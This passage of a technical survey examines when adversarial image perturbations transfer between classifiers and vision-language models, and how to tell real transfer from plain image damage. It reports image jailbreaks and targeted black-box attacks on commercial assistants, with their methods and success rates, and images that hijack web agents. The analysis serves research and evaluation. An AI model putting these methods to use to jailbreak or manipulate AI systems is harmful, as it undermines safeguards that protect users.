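The tightest limit, 16/255, gave the strongest transfer in four of the six pairs, and removing the limit gave the strongest in one. On the surrogates themselves, 16/255 was the weakest setting on average. The contrast was clearest for the image optimised on LLaVA. At 16/255, it made only 30.3% of LLaVA's own outputs toxic, but raised MiniGPT-4's rate from 34.8% without an attack to 44.8%. With larger limits or none, LLaVA's rate rose above 50%, while MiniGPT-4's fell below 34.8%.

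We would expect this pattern if extra freedom leads to overfitting, but the evidence is fairly weak. The bounded attacks started from a photograph of a panda and the unbounded ones from random noise, so the last column differs from the others in starting image as well as size limit. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the starting image made no difference, but their attacks barely transferred, so there was little transfer for it to affect. The averages also hide a lot of variation between pairs of models. Transfer from InstructBLIP to MiniGPT-4 rose steadily up to 64/255, and the unbounded image transferred best by far from LLaVA to InstructBLIP. The standard deviations, of up to 5.6 points, come from repeating the evaluation, so they probably understate the variation between runs of the attack.

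Qi and colleagues' main results table gives only the strongest of the four settings for each pair, so transfer looks more reliable than it would be for an attacker who had to choose a limit in advance. The measure is also easier to satisfy than a jailbreak, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe these results as an increase in toxicity on unseen models, not as full transfer of a jailbreak.

### Limiting shape instead of size

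If too much freedom is the problem, restricting the shape of the pattern should help even when its size is unrestricted. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. In an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what it contributes, they compared images optimised with and without constraints that favour smooth patterns and patterns that still work after small changes in position, angle and scale. The images had no ε limit to keep them close to a photograph.

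The surrogate was Qwen2-VL, and the other models were LLaVA-1.6, GLM-4.1V and two more from the Qwen family. The table gives success rates on two sets of harmful requests, as judged by a language model.

| Condition | Surrogate, SafeBench | Other four models, SafeBench | Surrogate, AdvBench | Other four models, AdvBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No image | 15.9% | 40.8% | 10.2% | 25.5% |
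| Image without the constraints | 89.8% | 52.0% | 63.3% | 29.9% |
| Image with the constraints | 81.6% | 71.8% | 72.7% | 57.6% |

On SafeBench requests, dropping the constraints raised success on the surrogate by 8 points and lowered it on the other models by 20. Cui and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting to the surrogate. On AdvBench requests, dropping the constraints hurt transfer even more, but it also lowered success on the surrogate, so there was no trade-off between the two.

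The averages for the other models include LLaVA-1.6, which complied with 92% of the SafeBench requests when it got no image. Schaeffer and colleagues raised this kind of baseline problem about Niu and colleagues' results. Without LLaVA-1.6, the SafeBench averages for the other three models are 23.7% with no image, 41.4% without the constraints and 66.4% with them. The constraints then account for more of the attack's success, and even the unconstrained image does noticeably better than no image. Schaeffer and colleagues found no such improvement between dissimilar models, but Cui and colleagues used a different training objective and judge.

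The ablation removed all the constraints at once, including one that discouraged extreme pixel values, so it doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of shape. It also had no condition with a small ε in place of the constraints, so we can't tell whether a size limit would have worked as well.

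## Whether a large budget measures transfer or plain image damage

If an attacker changes a photograph of a cat so much that it no longer shows a cat, every model will get it wrong, including models that have nothing in common with the surrogate. High untargeted success at a large budget could therefore mean only that the attack ruined the images, which would not be evidence that the models share a weakness.

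Plain damage and a shared weakness should grow at different rates. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss is roughly

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the target's gradient at the original image and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Random noise is as likely to point against g as along it, so the gradient term g · δ averages out to zero. Noise raises the loss only through the curvature term, which grows with the square of the perturbation's length. A perturbation that is well aligned with g also gains from the gradient term, which grows in proportion to length. Cutting the budget from 16/255 to 4/255 should therefore weaken the benefit of alignment about fourfold and the damage about sixteenfold. The approximation is rough at 16/255 and useless at ε = 1, but it explains why a small budget is a sensible test for anyone who wants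 to rule out damage.

### Plain PGD under looser and stricter tests

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Hanrui Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the 2026 benchmark, criticise the usual untargeted test at 16/255. They think it misleads researchers in two ways. Distortion alone may lower accuracy, and researchers may credit transfer to similar architectures when it depends more on whether both models were trained to resist attack. They propose four controls:

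- Run untargeted attacks at 4/255. This is their main test.
- Run targeted attacks at 16/255, because a spoiled picture is unlikely to produce one chosen label.
- Attack from an ordinary model to a robust one with the same architecture, and the other way round, to see whether the architecture alone is enough for transfer.
- Use only images that every model in the comparison gets right before the attack, so that earlier mistakes don't count as successes.

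The attacks were built on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested on 500 images against three newer classifiers, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. The table compares plain PGD with OPS, the strongest of the six purpose-built transfer attacks tested.

| Test | PGD on the surrogate | PGD on the three unseen models | OPS on the three unseen models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 100% | 6.2% | 71.9% |
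| Untargeted, 4/255 | 100% | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Targeted, 4/255 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Hanrui Wang and colleagues call the targeted test at 4/255 overly strict because nearly every attack scores about zero on it. Transfer at 4/255 was also low between models with the same architecture. PGD images built on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and images built on the robust model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

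The fall in OPS's success from 71.9% to 14.3% is consistent with image damage but doesn't establish it, because a perturbation along a direction that the models share would also have less effect at a quarter of the length. The targeted results are similarly limited, because Liu and colleagues' 2016 maps suggested that models can share a weakness but give different wrong labels. Success on these stricter tests is good evidence of a shared weakness, but failure doesn't show that damage caused the success on the looser test.

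PGD's 6.2% is some evidence against the damage explanation, because it shows that a perturbation held to 16/255 doesn't necessarily spoil a photograph for these three classifiers. However, PGD's perturbations are shorter than those of most transfer attacks.

The same paper reports that PGD's average success at 16/255 rose to 78.5% when the surrogate was a Swin-B trained to resist attack. Hanrui Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the loose test overestimates transfer. But the budget was the same and only the surrogate had changed, so the rise could also come from a perturbation direction that transfers better. They didn't test random noise of the same length, which would have shown how much of the 78.5% came from plain image damage.

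Zheng and colleagues give a different reason for the move to smaller budgets, which is that 16/255 has become easy for strong attacks.

### Defences that clean the image first

A purifier is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Some purifiers blur or compress the image, and others use a diffusion model, which adds noise and then generates a clean picture from the result. Hanrui Wang and colleagues used PGD to attack one diffusion purifier followed by an ordinary ResNet-50. They took 40 steps of 1/255 and averaged each gradient over five runs because the purifier's output varies randomly. They then tested the resulting images on eight other purifiers, each followed by the same ResNet-50.

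| Untargeted budget | Average success | Lowest success on a purifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 80.4% | 58.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 100% |

The averages include the ResNet-50 with no purifier. Without that model, the average at 4/255 is 79.5%. The defences' failure rates range from 58.0% to 96.2% at 4/255, but at 16/255 every defence fails on every image, so the test can't be used at that size to distinguish weak purifiers from strong ones.

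Image damage can't explain much of the success at 4/255. Ordinary PGD images, built at the same budget on the ResNet-50 alone, caused errors only 16.5% of the time on average across the eight purifiers. Some of those errors would have happened anyway, because the purifiers caused mistakes on an average of 7.3% of images before any attack (13% for a simple averaging filter), and the experiment didn't fully control for this. But the targeted attack at 16/255 succeeded 80.9% of the time across the eight purifiers, or 82.3% with the undefended model included, and image damage alone wouldn't produce the attacker's chosen label that often.

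These results show less about unseen classifiers, because every pipeline ended in the same ResNet-50 and the attacker had its weights. Only the purifier was unfamiliar. The researchers shared the classifier deliberately to isolate the purifier's effect, and they note that sharing it didn't guarantee transfer. Images built through the averaging filter fooled one of the diffusion purifiers only 7.4% of the time.

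### A success rate that barely moves

In the medical-imaging study by Curl and colleagues, black-box success barely changed across budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. It stayed between 91.4% and 92.8% on three vision transformers and between 75.5% and 79.0% on convolutional networks. The images were tissue slides, pictures of skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays.

The networks had no training on the medical labels, so they may have been wrong about most images before any attack. The success rate includes those earlier mistakes, because it is the share of altered images that the target gets wrong, whether or not it got the original right. Curl and colleagues don't report accuracy on unaltered images. Even with no attack, a model that guesses at random would have a "success rate" of 86% with seven skin conditions, 89% with nine tissue types and 80% with five retinal categories.

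The comparison between attacks also suggests that a large budget measures image damage more than transfer. Six of the seven methods had black-box success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, although they include a single-step attack and an attack designed for transfer, whose rates usually differ widely. The seventh scored 92.3%, but it combined gradients from all the surrogates in an architectural family and was tested within that family, so it had probably used the target's own gradients.

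A flat curve can have at least three causes:

- The target was already getting most of the images wrong, so the attack had little to add.
- The attack worked on nearly every image at the smallest budget, so a larger one couldn't help.
- The search didn't make good use of the larger budget, as with Kurakin and colleagues' one-step attack on its own surrogate.

Image quality in the medical study fell as ε rose, so the perturbations did grow. The target's error rate at ε = 0 would distinguish between the first two causes. If it were already 75%, the attack would have added almost nothing, whereas if it were 20%, most of the effect would have come from the first 2/255.

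*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) tested whether adversarial images built using neural networks also fool older kinds of classifier that rely on a hand-designed summary of edge directions. Under the one-step attack, one such classifier's accuracy fell from about 74% on clean images to 31.0% at 4/255 and 13.2% at 8/255, with no sign of a plateau.

That steep curve is better evidence that the perturbations caused the errors, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of model share a weakness. A one-step attack moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget, which would disturb edges across the image. The paper attributes the fall in accuracy to increasingly corrupted features, and the one-step attack did more harm than PGD in every configuration.

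### Comparing an attack with an unoptimised change

The most direct control is to alter the image by the same amount without using the surrogate. Carlini and colleagues advise testing random noise of the correct norm, with at least 10,000 draws per image, and checking that it succeeds less often than a white-box attack. For transfer, one draw per image is a fairer comparison, because an attacker without access to the target can't tell which of 10,000 draws works. Liu and colleagues (2016) ran a noise control of this kind, and the noise did far less harm than the attack.

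Let s be the attack's success rate and c the control's. The share of the remaining images on which the attack succeeds is

(s − c) / (1 − c)

If an attack fools the target on 60% of images and noise fools it on 20%, the corrected success rate is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. At a larger budget the rates might be 95% and 90%, which also gives 0.5 despite the much higher raw success rate. The corrected rate becomes unreliable as the noise rate approaches 100%. With 500 test images and noise that fools the target on 490, only ten images are left on which to judge the attack.

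Random noise is a weak control if the attack's perturbation has visible structure, because a structured pattern may hide more of the object than fine static does. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used a better control in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They built perturbations on ten networks with a size limit of 32/255 and showed the images to people for about 63 milliseconds. In the control condition, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept its size and nearly all its statistics but broke the match between the pattern and the picture. They also rescaled the photographs' pixel values to between 40 and 215, so that neither version of the perturbation would push pixels past black or white.

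Elsayed and colleagues added a condition in which neither available answer was right. For example, a person choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog". Image damage could make that choice harder but wouldn't favour either answer. They found that perturbations that transferred strongly between networks also influenced the choices of people who had little time.

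For patches, the equivalent control is an unoptimised patch of the same size and style. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) compared an optimised patch with a rectangle of noise and with a piece of forehead from another person's photograph. The noise had little effect on ArcFace, the surrogate, and some effect on FaceNet, the unseen model. The forehead patch succeeded on FaceNet over 64% of the time, and the optimised patch over 86%. With noise as the only control, much of the effect of any skin-like patch would have been wrongly attributed to optimisation.

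A control also has to account for how well each model performs before the pattern is optimised. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) measured how much more an optimised pattern hurt object detectors than random patterns in the same colours did. Some smaller detectors seemed less affected than larger ones, but scores on the random patterns differed by about 20 points between the smallest and largest models in a family, and a small detector that already scores low on those patterns has less accuracy to lose.

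Chen and colleagues compared attacks at equal perturbation length, which removes one source of unequal damage. This comparison doesn't measure how much damage all the attacks have in common, so it can't replace a control without optimisation.

### Can a person still recognise the picture?

People can judge whether an image still shows its original subject, even when they notice that it has been altered. In the trials reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted most altered images at 4/255 and above, and over 80% of them at 8/255. Elsayed and colleagues nevertheless chose 32/255 because they judged that a person with unlimited time would still give the images their original labels.

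*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) tested how well people recognize altered handwritten digits, with 349 online participants across its experiments. They identified 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 71% of altered ones once the distortion passed a threshold. A later benchmark, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), sets its largest budget at the smallest ε that either confuses people or cuts a robust model's accuracy below 25%.

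If people can still recognise the subject, the attack hasn't destroyed it, though it may have removed detail that models need more than people do. In some cases an attack both damages the image and exploits a weakness that models share. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes an experiment in which people who saw only the perturbations named the photographs' subjects much more often than the 5% expected from guessing. These perturbations contained features of the original object, apparently because they worked by masking it. Masking damages the picture, and it transfers because many models rely on the features it hides.

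The wrong labels can also help distinguish transfer from image damage. Zhao and colleagues found that one generator-based attack made a classifier label almost every image "harp". Other attacks often led to labels associated with texture, such as "brain coral". In such cases the model may be classifying the added pattern, which an error count alone would not show.

### Applying the controls at ε = 1

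Several of these controls stop working when the perturbation has no size limit. Noise that uses the whole pixel range erases the photograph, so models can misclassify nearly every control image, which makes the attack's advantage impossible to measure. Turning the perturbation upside down doesn't work either, because its values are then added to different pixels and push many of them below 0 or above 1. When the search starts from noise instead of a photograph, a researcher could turn the whole finished image upside down.

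A targeted goal is still useful at ε = 1, but it needs an extra check because an attacker with no limit can replace the image with a real photograph of the target class. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) makes this point in criticising a defence whose developers claimed that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at a distortion of 2.0, twice the pixel range. A swapped photograph would appear to transfer perfectly without exploiting any weakness in the models. Researchers therefore need to check that people don't see the target class in the altered image, or compare the attack with an ordinary picture of that class. Brown and colleagues made this comparison with a photograph of a toaster.

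An unbounded search can also fail on the model it attacks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a VGG-16 network that reads marks on ballots had 0% accuracy under attack at 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the search at 255/255 must have missed adversarial images that the search at 64/255 found. A low success rate at ε = 1 therefore doesn't show that the images are undamaged.

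How much the objection matters depends on how success is defined. It applies strongly to untargeted attacks on whole photographs. It also applies to the Adversarial Confusion Attack at ε = 1, despite that attack's noise-baseline ratio. The false descriptions from GPT-5.1 and o3 are harder to explain as damage, because a model can respond to an unreadable image by calling it static, as Gemini 3.0 did. The objection hardly applies to image jailbreaks, because ruining a picture doesn't normally make a model comply with a harmful request, and Schaeffer and colleagues' images had no original subject to preserve.

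### When the attacker doesn't care

An attacker who only wants a system to fail may not care whether a perturbation exploits a weakness the models share or simply damages the image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that researchers should base an attack's limits on what a real attacker has to preserve. Someone streaming a boxing match illegally must keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping and other obvious changes. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic case in which the change had to be impossible to notice and found no compelling one.

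This is a good reply to the claim that large perturbations are unrealistic. It also means that a test at 4/255 is better for isolating a shared weakness but can understate the danger from an attacker who has no reason to stay within that limit.

Despite this reply, untargeted success at ε = 1 still doesn't measure transfer. If damaging the image is enough, an attacker needs neither gradients nor a surrogate. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of an attacker who could design a subtle pattern for a stop sign that may or may not fool a car's vision system, or could knock the sign over, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Cars already have to cope with missing signs, so they need a defence against this failure whether or not their classifiers share any weaknesses.

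Whether image damage is enough also depends on the attacker's goal. It may hide a stop sign, but it won't unlock a stolen phone, which has to recognise one particular face. Separating damage from a shared weakness also helps predict which models an attack is likely to affect. Damage that makes a picture unrecognisable should affect almost any model, including future ones, while a shared weakness helps the attacker only against models that have it.

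## Small-budget attacks that transfer

A fixed ε limits how much an attack can degrade a photograph, but the transfer rates of two attacks with the same ε can differ by a factor of thirty. An attacker who can't raise ε can still choose a different surrogate model or change the search's objective, and either change often affects transfer more than doubling ε would.

### Slightly robust surrogates

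Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, makes the network harder to attack directly. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that it also makes attacks built on that network transfer better to other models, provided that the perturbations used in training are very small.

They used versions of ResNet-50 trained with different limits on the ℓ2 norm of the perturbations, from 0 (ordinary training) to 5. The attack's limit was always 16/255. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they drew a wrong class at random, then ran a targeted attack for 300 steps with momentum, random changes to the image and smoothed gradients. The table gives the percentage of altered images that other networks assigned to the chosen class. CLIP classifies each image by picking the label whose text best matches it.

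| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |
| Average of all ten targets | 35.0% | 62.5% | 52.2% |

The best training budget was about 0.1 for every convolutional target and larger for the transformers ViT and CLIP. A budget of 0.1 spread evenly over 150,528 values comes to less than a tenth of one brightness level per value, and the attack's own perturbations could be more than 200 times as long.

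These figures come from an attack that raises the target class's raw score. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which saturates once the surrogate is confident, the ordinary surrogate averaged 10.3% success. Changing both the loss and the surrogate multiplied average success by six at the same ε.

Springer and colleagues did not vary the attack's budget, but a larger budget alone would probably have helped little. In 2016, Liu and colleagues found that targeted attacks on a single ordinary surrogate transferred only slightly better when the perturbations were a third larger.

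### Why a small training budget helps

An ordinary network can use any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint ones that a slight change to the image would reverse. Separately trained networks may well learn to use different faint patterns. Springer and colleagues suggest that training against small perturbations gives a network features that overlap with those of many other networks.

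A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a feature pushes the network towards the right answer by an amount u on average, and a perturbation of length 1 can push it the other way by s. If the training budget is ρ, the feature's worth to the network in the worst case is

u − ρ · s

For example, a faint texture might have u = 0.1 and s = 5, a clearer pattern u = 1 and s = 2, and a bold shape u = 1 and s = 0.5. With ρ = 0, all three are worth using. With ρ = 0.1, the texture's worth falls to −0.4, so training discards it and keeps the other two. With ρ = 1, training also discards the pattern and keeps only the shape.

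An attack on the first network may use its budget on a texture that the target ignores. An attack on the last doesn't change the clearer pattern, so an ordinary target that uses that pattern may still give the right answer. An attack on the middle network transfers best. This picture is oversimplified because features in real networks interact, but it produces a peak in transfer at a small training budget.

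Springer and colleagues tested for shared features without using class labels. They altered one photograph, again within 16/255, until the surrogate's features (from the layer just before its output) resembled those of a second photograph. They measured the cosine similarity between the two photographs' features in other networks, averaged over 9,900 pairs. In VGG-16 the similarity was 0.33 with the ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with a training budget of 0.1 and 0.33 again with a budget of 5. In ViT it rose from 0.07 to about 0.20, then fell to 0.09.

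This is good evidence that slightly robust networks share more features with other networks, and the peaks are close to those for targeted attacks. The reason for the decline at large training budgets is less certain, but Springer and colleagues speculate that highly robust networks don't use features that ordinary ones rely on. All their surrogates were ResNet-50s, so other architectures might peak at different training budgets.

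### Robust surrogates against robust targets

Springer and colleagues found that when the targets were also adversarially trained, transfer kept improving as the surrogates became more robust. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) studied this case on a larger scale by adversarially training 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

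Testing every pair would have taken too much computation, so the researchers chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 16/255. The attack was untargeted and used momentum, and at each step it averaged gradients over copies of the image at different brightness levels. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

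| Images | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Built on ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Built on adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Awad and colleagues call this a paradox, and warn that defending one model may give attackers a better surrogate for attacking others. The warning applies most strongly to adversarially trained targets, where the choice of surrogate made a difference of 35 points, compared with only six for ordinary targets.

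Springer and colleagues' results suggest a reason for the small gain. An ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 3, well above the training budgets that worked best against ordinary networks. The comparison is rough because ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training differ.

The low accuracy of 13.2% is also less surprising than it may seem, because these targets were trained against changes of 2/255 and the attack was eight times that size. Direct PGD attacks at 5/255 cut their accuracy to between 6% and 13%. It is harder to explain why they withstood the ordinary surrogates' images so well. Hanrui Wang and colleagues similarly concluded that transfer depends heavily on whether both models were trained to resist attack.

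Awad and colleagues' explanation is that adversarially trained models rely on the same meaningful parts of a picture. They mapped which pixels most influenced two versions of DenseNet-121 on a photograph of an ostrich. The adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. A few example maps are weak evidence by themselves, but they agree with Springer and colleagues' measurements.

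### Matching the features of another picture

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to make vision-language models produce particular sentences, and their images hardly transferred at all. Other attacks, such as PhysPatch, ignore the words. They alter a photograph so that an image encoder gives it nearly the same features as a second picture of the attacker's choosing:

maximise cos( f(x + δ), f(x_target) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

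Here f is the surrogate encoder and cos is the cosine similarity between two lists of features. If the attack transfers, the target model describes the second picture in its usual wording. This probably transfers more easily than an attack that aims for an exact sentence, because encoders trained on similar images are likely to extract similar features from the same picture, even if the language models behind them phrase things differently.

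The objective alone isn't enough. AttackVLM, the 2023 method that PhysPatch outperformed, matches whole pictures using a single encoder and almost never fools current commercial models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which uses several encoders and compares a random crop of the altered image with a random crop of the target picture at each step. Cropping puts recognisable detail from the target picture in many parts of the perturbation.

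M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5. With smaller perturbations, whose average sizes match limits of about 8/255 and 4/255, success fell to 82% and then 26% on GPT-4o, and to 5% and then 1% on Claude 3.5.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, examined why M-Attack's search was inefficient. Two successive crops of the same image could overlap heavily and still give gradients almost at right angles to each other, so each step undid or ignored much of the previous one. They treat the gradient from one crop as a part that all crops share plus a part peculiar to that crop. If the search averages K crops before each step, the variance of the result is at most

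σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ · σ²

where σ² is the variance for a single crop and ρ is now the average correlation between the crops' peculiar parts. With ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, the variance falls to about a fifth. Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages over crops in this way and steadies the goal by adding pictures similar to the target picture. The similarity between successive gradients rose from near zero to about 0.2.

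### The same attacks at three budgets

Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues then compared five attacks at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 on 100 pairs of pictures. The targets were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol also scored how well each answer matched the target picture. The table gives average success over the five models. Length is again the root-mean-square change per value on the 0 to 255 scale.

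| Attack | Length at 16/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttackVLM | 10.7 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.6 | 2.6% | 4.6% | 14.4% |
| AnyAttack | 14.5 | 0.8% | 6.6% | 30.4% |
| M-Attack | 9.4 | 10.2% | 35.0% | 57.4% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 | 25.8% | 62.2% | 76.8% |

Quadrupling the budget improved AttackVLM's transfer by almost nothing. M-Attack's perturbations were the shortest of the five and transferred better than all but M-Attack-V2's, so length doesn't explain the ranking.

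At 8/255, improving the search helped about as much as doubling the budget. M-Attack-V2 at 8/255 did slightly better on average than M-Attack at 16/255. It was ahead on four of the five models but behind on Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 69% to 88%. At 4/255, the smallest budget, doubling the budget helped M-Attack more than improving the search did. So the budget still matters a great deal for an effective attack, at least up to 8/255, though M-Attack-V2's gains shrank beyond that.

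More varied surrogates helped too. When Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues added two models of different types to their four CLIP encoders, the attack's success rate at 16/255 rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra, from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 76% to 83% on GPT-6 Luna. Doubling the budget from 8/255 had added 9 to 24 points on the same three models.

Differences of this size on a single model need some caution because M-Attack-V2's rate on GPT-6 Luna at 16/255 was 76% in the main comparison but 58% in the budget sweep. In a larger, more reliable test on 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 scored 53% on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Grok 4.7, while M-Attack scored 28% and 87%.

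The judge's scoring was also fairly lenient. Against Claude Sonnet 5.5, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 97% of the time by the judge's score, but only 48% of the model's answers contained every keyword that people had listed for the target picture.

The attacks were targeted, so image damage can't explain these results. The changes also weren't obvious to people. Participants looking for altered images picked out 42% of those at 16/255 and 27% of those at 8/255.

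### A study that found little transfer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Encoder-based Adversarial Transferability against Large Vision-Language Models*, seem to contradict this. They ran four published attacks at 8/255 on 1,000 photographs and tested the resulting images on eight vision-language models. Three attacks disturbed the features of one CLIP encoder, and the fourth attacked a complete vision-language model, BLIP-2. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4.1 judged that the tested model's caption no longer fitted the original photograph.

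The best of the four, VT-Attack, succeeded 99.8% of the time on OpenFlamingo, which contains the same encoder. Its success rate was about 31% on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which have different encoders. No attack had a success rate above 11.0% on GPT-4o or 7.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. These attacks only had to cause a wrong caption, which should be easier than causing a specific one.

Xinwei Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why a perturbation may fail to transfer. First, different models attend to different parts of a picture, so a perturbation concentrated on the parts the surrogate attends to may miss what the target uses. Second, a vision-language model represents an object through many patches, any few of which may be enough to identify it, so an attack that disturbs only some of them can leave the answer unchanged. When the researchers masked most of a dog, LLaVA still recognised it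 from what was left.

Their own remedy was to give the parts of the picture that match its caption a larger share of the budget, while keeping the average limit at 8/255. With one surrogate, this reached 16.6% on GPT-4o. Doubling the budget to 16/255 raised that to at most about 20%.

A later version of the paper improves the search while keeping the limit at 8/255. It builds the same attacks on three CLIP encoders instead of one and randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient.

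| Attack | GPT-4o, basic | GPT-4o, improved | Gemini 2.0 Flash, basic | Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Away from the matching text | 7.0% | 52.0% | 5.6% | 45.6% |
| Away from the original image's features | 6.9% | 45.7% | 6.8% | 36.9% |
| VT-Attack | 11.0% | 64.3% | 7.6% | 58.5% |

With the same improvements, the researchers' own attack went from 16.6% to 80.0% on GPT-4o, a far larger gain than it got from doubling ε. The study's first result therefore shows poor transfer only for attacks on a single encoder with no measures against overfitting to it. This agrees with AttackVLM's near-zero scores, since that attack also relied on one encoder.

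### Related models

The same study measured how similarity between surrogate and target affects transfer. VT-Attack fooled LLaVA, which uses CLIP-L/14 as its encoder, 46.0% of the time when the surrogate was that encoder. The rate was 28.4% when the surrogate was a smaller CLIP encoder or SigLIP, another model trained on images and text, and 19.2% when it was DINOv2, which learns from images alone. Budget mattered less here, as most of the older attacks levelled off at 40% to 50% on LLaVA even at 16/255.

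A shared encoder doesn't guarantee success, since VT-Attack did far worse on LLaVA than on OpenFlamingo. Xinwei Zhang and colleagues attribute this to LLaVA's stronger language model. OpenFlamingo is also a weaker system, and in a separate test it misclassified 54% of unaltered small photographs, compared with 7% for LLaVA.

Awad and colleagues' results for individual pairs show that a close relative of the target can be a better surrogate than a robust model. Images built on an ordinary DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of the larger DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, but left the other seven ordinary targets at 17% to 53%. Images built on the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 were slightly less effective against DenseNet-201, leaving it at 12.0%. The ordinary relative also did better than the robust surrogate for a small and a large EfficientNet (14.4% against 22.9%) and for two vision transformers (33.9%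 against 39.5%). An attacker who knows the target's family gains little from a robust surrogate, unless the target is robust too.

For image jailbreaks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that surrogate models were useful only when they were nearly identical to the target. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) made images that cause a web agent to click on an item the attacker controls. They report that these images also work on vision-language models not used to make them.
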